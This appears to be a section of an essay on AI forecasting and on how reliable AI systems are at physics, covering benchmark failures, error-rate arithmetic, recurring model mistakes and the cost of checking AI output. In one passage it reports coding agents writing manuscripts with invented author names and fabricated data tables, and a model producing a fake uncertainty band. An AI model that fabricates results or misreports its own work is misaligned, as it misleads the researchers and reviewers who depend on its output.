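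Predictions that AI would keep failing at well-posed problems have mostly been wrong, while predictions that it wouldn't make independent discoveries have held up so far. This is some evidence that the two abilities really differ, but it is weaker than it looks, because a claim that AI hasn't made a great discovery in physics takes a long time to overturn. The eclipse test of general relativity came in 1919, four years after the theory. The standard in the Science 2.0 essay is a publicly recorded numerical prediction that an AI makes before the data exist and that independent experimenters then confirm. Even an agent that wrote down the right theory of quantum gravity this month probably wouldn't meet that standard for years.

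### Three readings of a failure

People who see the same failed test disagree about when general AI will arrive partly because they explain the failure differently. The test may be faulty. The system may have a gap that more scale and training will close. Or it may lack a mechanism, such as a way to learn from acting in the world, that no amount of the same training will supply.

If the test is faulty, the failure is not evidence about dates, and scores should level off at the share of questions that the grader marks correctly. Repairing the test and rerunning the same system can reveal this, because a large rise can't come from new abilities when the system hasn't changed. The Yale group exposed the problem in CMT-Benchmark this way, with GPT-5.6 Sol gaining 26 points under the same grader.

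If scale and training will close the gap, newer and larger systems of the same type should improve steadily on a sound test, including on cases unlike their training data. Unfamiliar cases matter because a model can improve on familiar ones by memorizing more of them. CritPt provides fairly good evidence for the view that scale and training will close the gap, since its problems are based on unpublished material and its authors kept nearly all of them private.

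If current systems lack a mechanism they need, larger versions should keep improving on familiar cases but stay poor on unfamiliar ones, and a differently built system of similar size should do much better on both. Some video results seem to fit the first prediction. On QuantiPhy, for example, scores rose with size on normal questions but not on altered ones. Few results fit the second prediction. V-JEPA did far better than other designs in simple scenes, but its successor was close to chance in harder ones.

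GPT-1900, a small model Michael Hla trained on old texts, shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations. Mentat reports that the model once concluded from experiments that light "must be composed of disconnected parts", which is close to Einstein's idea, but it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. Hla judged its near-misses to be "sophisticated plausibility matching rather than genuine physical intuition". His description suggests a missing mechanism, but a model this small might well do the same even if scale could provide everything it lacked.

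There isn't enough old text to train a much larger version of GPT-1900. A researcher could instead train a model of the same size on the same amount of modern text, with one discovery left out, and give it a similar puzzle. If that model failed too, while larger ones trained in the same way succeeded, size would be the likelier explanation for GPT-1900's failure.

It can also be unclear whether an improvement came from more training or a new mechanism. In NewtonBench, models that reasoned at length found far more laws than those that didn't. Forecasters who had predicted that language models would need a new mechanism could count extended reasoning as one, while those who had predicted that more training would be enough could point out that these are all still language models. Such predictions are useful only if forecasters specify in advance what would count as a new mechanism.

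Even if AGI requires a mechanism that current systems lack, it may not be far off. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers from October 2026. In it, 52.4 percent answered that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4 percent thought that current methods were enough and 26.2 percent that they might be. But 66 percent thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52.4 and 66 add up to 118.4, at least 19 of the 103 researchers must have held both views. The poll is small, but it shows that researchers hold both quite often.

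A forecaster can combine the readings by giving each one a probability and a delay. The following numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a test is faulty, which means no delay, a 40 percent chance of a gap that training will close in two years, and a 20 percent chance of a missing mechanism that will take ten. The average delay is

0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 years

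If someone then shows that the test is sound, the other two chances rise to 67 and 33 percent, and the average delay rises to about 4.7 years. So checking the answer key can change a forecast by nearly two years, even with no new information about what AI researchers will build.

A delay in mastering everyday physics may not delay AGI. Under a definition that requires every human cognitive ability, AGI arrives when the last of them does, so failures in everyday physics affect the date only if physical intuition is among the last abilities to arrive. If models master everyday physics in 2029 but can't run a long project reliably until 2032, the earlier physics failures don't change when AGI arrives.

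### Solving problems and choosing them

The surveys have separate questions about solving set mathematics problems and about choosing which problems to solve. In 2016, respondents expected AI to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, where the organisers set the problems, in 33.8 years. They expected it to prove publishable theorems routinely, "including generating the theorems to prove", in 43.4 years, almost ten years later. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to reach the Putnam standard within ten years and the theorem standard in 22, so the difference had grown to at least 12 years.

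AI will probably learn to solve set physics problems sooner than it learns to choose good research questions. Developers can train a model on millions of these problems because a program can mark each answer immediately. Nobody can mark a choice of research question that quickly, because its value may not be clear for years. Physical theories also have to be tested by experiment, which adds a delay that mathematics doesn't have, since a valid proof settles a mathematical question.

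However, an AI can be able to solve an easy question it chooses itself long before a hard one set by others. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, five years longer than they expected it to take to choose and prove ordinary publishable theorems.

The ability to choose may also improve faster than these forecasts imply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison by Favaro and Clark in which Claude models and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers 50 percent of the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. This is a sign of judgement, but AI research is a favourable field because many experiments need only a computer. Choosing the next step in a project is also easier than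 choosing a project.

A forecast that treats one of these abilities as a proxy for the other can go wrong in either direction. Someone who saw GPT-6 Astra solve 49 of the 50 TheoPhysEval problems and concluded that autonomous physicists were imminent would be assuming that there is no gap. If the gap were really ten years, the forecast would be ten years too early. Someone who saw agents propose dull questions and concluded that AI would matter little to physics for a decade would make the opposite mistake. At about $2.30 per problem, an agent with no taste could attempt a thousand calculations for $2,300, and physicists could then pick out the few that were worth having. (Reading a thousand results would cost them far more than that.)

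The AGI forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* depends on this issue. The blogger defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He thinks AI is in a sense already smart enough, because it can answer quantum physics problems that demand more intelligence than most office work. He sees the remaining problems as confusion, hallucination and a poor ability to act on its own.

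The physicists' reviews in FrontierPhysics partly support him, since they blamed lapses in rigour more often than any other cause and didn't consider gaps in knowledge a main weakness. But they also blamed about a third of the failures on poor physical intuition, and that is harder to describe as a lack of initiative. His dates also rely on an impression that qualities such as situational awareness are improving about as fast as the abilities that benchmarks measure. If they are improving more slowly, scores on physics problems will keep making AGI look closer than it is.

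## What failures in physics imply for trust

Someone who relies on an AI system today needs to know how often it is right and whether anyone would notice if it were wrong, whereas forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do. A system can solve very hard problems and still be a poor choice for work that nobody checks.

### Small error rates and long calculations

Suppose a derivation has 50 steps and a system gets each step right 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the whole derivation is right is

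0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

To raise the share of derivations it gets right to 90 percent, the system would have to get each step right about 99.8 percent of the time. It would also reach about 90 percent if it made as many mistakes as before but fixed nine out of ten of them before moving on.

Repeated attempts at a single problem call for a similar calculation. If a system is right in 60 percent of its attempts, its chance of giving at least four right answers in five is

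5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.34

Its pass@5 would still be about 99 percent.

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues defined a model's "consistently solved rate" as the share of CritPt challenges it solved in at least four of five attempts. GPT-5 with code and web search had an average accuracy of 12.6 percent, so its consistently solved rate can't have been more than about 16 percent (12.6/0.8).

In newer data from the Yale audit, Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.7 percent over four attempts at the corrected physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and solved 91.4 percent of the 116 questions at least once. That works out to 365 right answers and 99 wrong ones. Even on the 106 questions it solved at least once, the model was wrong about one time in seven.

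The model's wrong answers were concentrated in a minority of the questions. About two-thirds of them came from 19 questions, each of which it got right at most once. On the other 97, it was right 92 percent of the time. If every attempt had the same independent 78.7 percent chance of success, the model would almost never fail a question four times in a row, but it did so on ten. The average therefore describes few of the questions well, and a user who can't tell which questions the model usually fails doesn't know which success rate applies.

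### Errors that return on every attempt

On 45 of the 462 questions across all six corrected benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts. Ansari and colleagues looked for patterns in these failures and found that the model often had the necessary physics knowledge.

Sometimes the model answered a related question instead of the one asked. One problem asked for the sum of the symmetry factors of three vacuum diagrams, which physicists use to calculate the properties of empty space. In all four attempts, the model found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals and got about 0.09 instead of 192. Physicists normally divide each diagram by its symmetry factor, so the model may have carried on with the usual calculation. In all four attempts at a problem about sodium light passing through two slits, it used a wavelength that the question had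 explicitly excluded.

In other cases the model overlooked possibilities that the question allowed. It accepted a claim that a material was superconducting, although the electrons' rate of hopping between sites could be zero. In that case electrons can still form pairs, but they can't move between sites, so the material can't superconduct. In one CritPt challenge, all four attempts left out the complex phase of some parameters, which can change the sign of the answer.

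The model also used valid results where they didn't apply. In three of four attempts at one problem, it took an extra minus sign from a published paper that was correct but calculated a different quantity. In all four attempts at another problem, about a projectile that explodes in flight, it misapplied an argument about the centre of mass.

An invented example shows what goes wrong. A shell reaches the top of its path 80 metres above flat ground and 200 metres from the gun, moving horizontally at 50 metres per second. If it stayed intact, with gravity at 10 metres per second squared and no air resistance, it would fall for 4 seconds and land 400 metres from the gun. Instead, it explodes at the top into two equal pieces, and one lands at the gun. Where does the other piece land?

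The obvious answer, 800 metres, assumes that the two pieces land at the same time, as they do if the explosion throws them apart horizontally. The explosion doesn't change the motion of the centre of mass, which then comes down at 400 metres, halfway between the pieces.

Now suppose it throws the first piece downwards at 30 metres per second and the other upwards at the same speed. The first piece lands after 2 seconds, so it must have travelled back towards the gun at 100 metres per second. Conservation of momentum then gives the other piece a forward speed of 200 metres per second. It stays in the air for 8 seconds and lands at

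200 + 200 × 8 = 1,800 metres

If the explosion throws the first piece upwards and the second downwards, the second lands at 450 metres. The centre-of-mass law holds in every case while both pieces are in the air. But once one piece hits the ground, the ground also pushes on it, so we can no longer use the two landing points to work out where the centre of mass would have landed.

Asking again doesn't help with a mistake like this. If a system were right 60 percent of the time and its errors were independent, the majority answer from five attempts would be right about 68 percent of the time. But if every attempt relies on the same false assumption, all five repeat the mistake, and their agreement makes it look more credible. A simulation might not expose it either. If the simulation also launches both pieces horizontally, it will confirm the 800 metres. Physicists found this kind of circular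 self-verification in Astra's research projects.

Using a different model is a somewhat better check. The physicist Steve Hsu has one model propose an idea and a second check it, and he ran the final checks on his disputed 2025 paper with two further models. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he finds that using a second model noticeably improves the results but thinks an expert is still necessary. Models from different companies learn from much of the same literature, so an argument that misleads one could easily mislead the others.

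### Do people notice?

Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) tested this in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* They gave 102 first- and second-year physics students three mechanics questions, each with four answers, and told them that ChatGPT had written all the answers. In fact, the researchers had written one good answer to each question. ChatGPT had written the other three, which were all wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading.

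On the easy and medium questions, the students rated the researchers' solution as the most accurate. On the hardest, a fluid dynamics question about material that most of them didn't know, they rated one of ChatGPT's answers just as highly. Students who claimed to know more about a topic were better at distinguishing the good solution from the others. The students saw little difference in the quality of the writing, so they couldn't use it to spot wrong answers.

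In *Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), 39 people with a physics background worked on exercises, 12 using a search engine and 27 using ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users mistakenly accepted nearly half of the solutions they produced with it as correct.

Both studies used the ChatGPT of 2023, which made many more mistakes than current systems do. Fewer mistakes mean less harm, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. A user who has seen 20 right answers in a row is also likely to check the next one less carefully. We would need a new experiment with current systems to know which effect is larger.

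The evidence on experts here comes from cases, not comparable experiments. Schwartz noticed Claude's fake uncertainty band because he knew what the plot should contain. Hsu expects that even PhD students who use AI in frontier research will produce large volumes of subtly wrong work, and he says experts can miss a model's mistakes too.

*Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) compared two coding agents on simulated data from the Einstein Telescope, a planned gravitational-wave detector. Each agent ran the analysis twice and wrote a manuscript each time. Both of Claude Code's manuscripts had invented author names and affiliations, which any reader who knew the team would notice. Both also had a table of plausible mass values that the analysis had never recorded. That error would be easy to miss, because a reader would have to compare the table with the output files to discover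 it. Neither of Codex's manuscripts contained such fabrications, though two runs per agent are too few for a general comparison.

A model's stated confidence would be a useful warning if the model were well calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the answers it gave with 90 percent confidence were right. In early 2025, Humanity's Last Exam reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 answered fewer than one question in ten correctly but usually stated high confidence in their answers. Their calibration errors were above 70 percent, where zero is perfect.

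Faulty answer keys make that result look worse than it was, because a correct, confident answer counts as overconfidence when the key is wrong. The Yale auditors rejected 86 of the 202 physics questions they considered. But models this weak are unlikely to have been right on most of the faulty questions, so faulty keys probably explain only part of the measured overconfidence. Newer models may be better calibrated, and users would have to test that on questions like their own.

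### The cost of checking

Sky News Arabia describes a researcher who asked ChatGPT and Claude for ideas in high-energy physics, then let them choose a topic and draft a paper together. They finished the draft in hours, but people took weeks to check it. *AI usage in string theory, a case study* (2026) suggests that this way of working may become common. Physicists usually do long calculations before writing a paper, but they could have an AI write the whole paper first and do the calculations afterwards to check it.

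Whether an agent saves a physicist time depends on how often its drafts are right. Suppose a project would take ten weeks by hand, while an agent can draft it in an afternoon and a careful check takes three weeks. If 60 percent of drafts are right and the physicist throws away the rest, each good paper requires an average of 3/0.6, or 5, weeks of checking. If only 25 percent are right, it requires 12 weeks, which is longer than doing the work by hand. In practice, the physicist might find a mistake on the first day, or repair it instead of starting again. The calculation also assumes that a new draft is just as likely to be right after a failed one, which is false if the agent keeps making the same mistake.

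Some results are much easier to check, such as Claude's nine-loop calculation in particle physics. According to the mathematician Peter Woit's blog post *Some HEP-TH News*, Claude did the work for one to two thousand dollars, with little prompting beyond instructions to keep going. Lance Dixon already had techniques that could validate the result, so nobody had to trust Claude's account of how it got there.

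Mathematicians can often have a computer check a proof, using a language such as Lean. The program confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the statement the author intended. Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son's generation thrive?* reports that researchers found places where the written and computer-checked versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof don't fully match, though nobody has shown that the result is wrong. OpenAI later released 722 mathematics papers, and by mid-October it had withdrawn three and revised 14. That is about 2 percent of the total, and it counts only papers whose problems were found in the first weeks.

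In *Some Notes on AI*, Woit argues that AI agents are better at being convincing than at being right, and that proof checking can rarely correct this in fundamental physics. The particle theorist Nathaniel Craig, who is visiting OpenAI for a year, has found an exception. His 123-page paper deals with a long-standing problem in putting certain particles on a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for continuous space and time. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit quotes Craig as saying that he and his colleagues proposed the tests, including verification in Lean, and that Astra carried them out. Woit also notes that Craig doesn't seem to have written about lattice theory before. An author working outside his own field relies more on such tests because he has less experience spotting wrong steps.

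Readers face the same problem. From January to October 2026, physicists submitted about 30 percent more preprints in high-energy theory than in the same period of 2025, according to Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8 percent. Schwartz thinks that many of the new papers, though poorly written, probably contain solid science, but nobody has time to read them all.

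The number of people who can check AI answers may also fall. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Understanding AI that students learn the concepts behind physics by working through many routine calculations. If agents take over those calculations, fewer students may acquire the knowledge that helped Dahlkemper's participants recognise bad answers.

### From physics to other uses

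The best models still make confident mistakes in physics, even though answers can be checked against answer keys, conservation laws and simulations. This may mean we should be very wary of AI in areas where nobody can check the answers. The persistent errors support this conclusion because they have little to do with physics. A system asked about a contract can also answer a slightly different question, overlook a permitted case or apply a rule where it doesn't hold. In physics, a specialist can usually establish that an answer is wrong. Where nobody can, developers can't easily train the error away, and users won't learn to expect it.

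A system's error rate in physics doesn't predict its error rate in other subjects, though. A single wrong sign ruins a long derivation, while much everyday advice is useful even if it is slightly off. Many of the physics questions are also far harder than what most people ask, and most of the failures that the Yale group reviewed came from faults in the tests. Failures in physics are still a good reason not to treat fluency, confidence or repeated agreement as proof in other subjects.

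The alternative is to measure reliability separately for each use, since a system that is unreliable in one role may be valuable in another. Astra found errors in experts' own solutions to TheoPhysEval problems, including one by Karch. He now has it check one of his old papers every day, and it comments on nearly all of them. Frequent false alarms are acceptable here because an author can quickly dismiss them by looking at the line in question, but a paper in which Astra finds nothing could still be wrong.

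The lower the error rate a user needs to confirm, the more answers they have to check. If a user checks 100 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 percent, because at a 3 percent error rate only about 5 percent of such samples would contain no errors (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the user would have to check about 30,000 answers and find no errors. If each check takes three weeks, one person would need almost six years to check the first 100.

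The sample must also resemble the cases that matter. The weather models did well on average but missed the strongest storms. Where nobody can establish the right answer, users can't measure the system's reliability directly. They could test it on similar questions with known answers, or on predictions that will soon prove right or wrong, but they would be assuming that it is equally reliable on the questions nobody can check.
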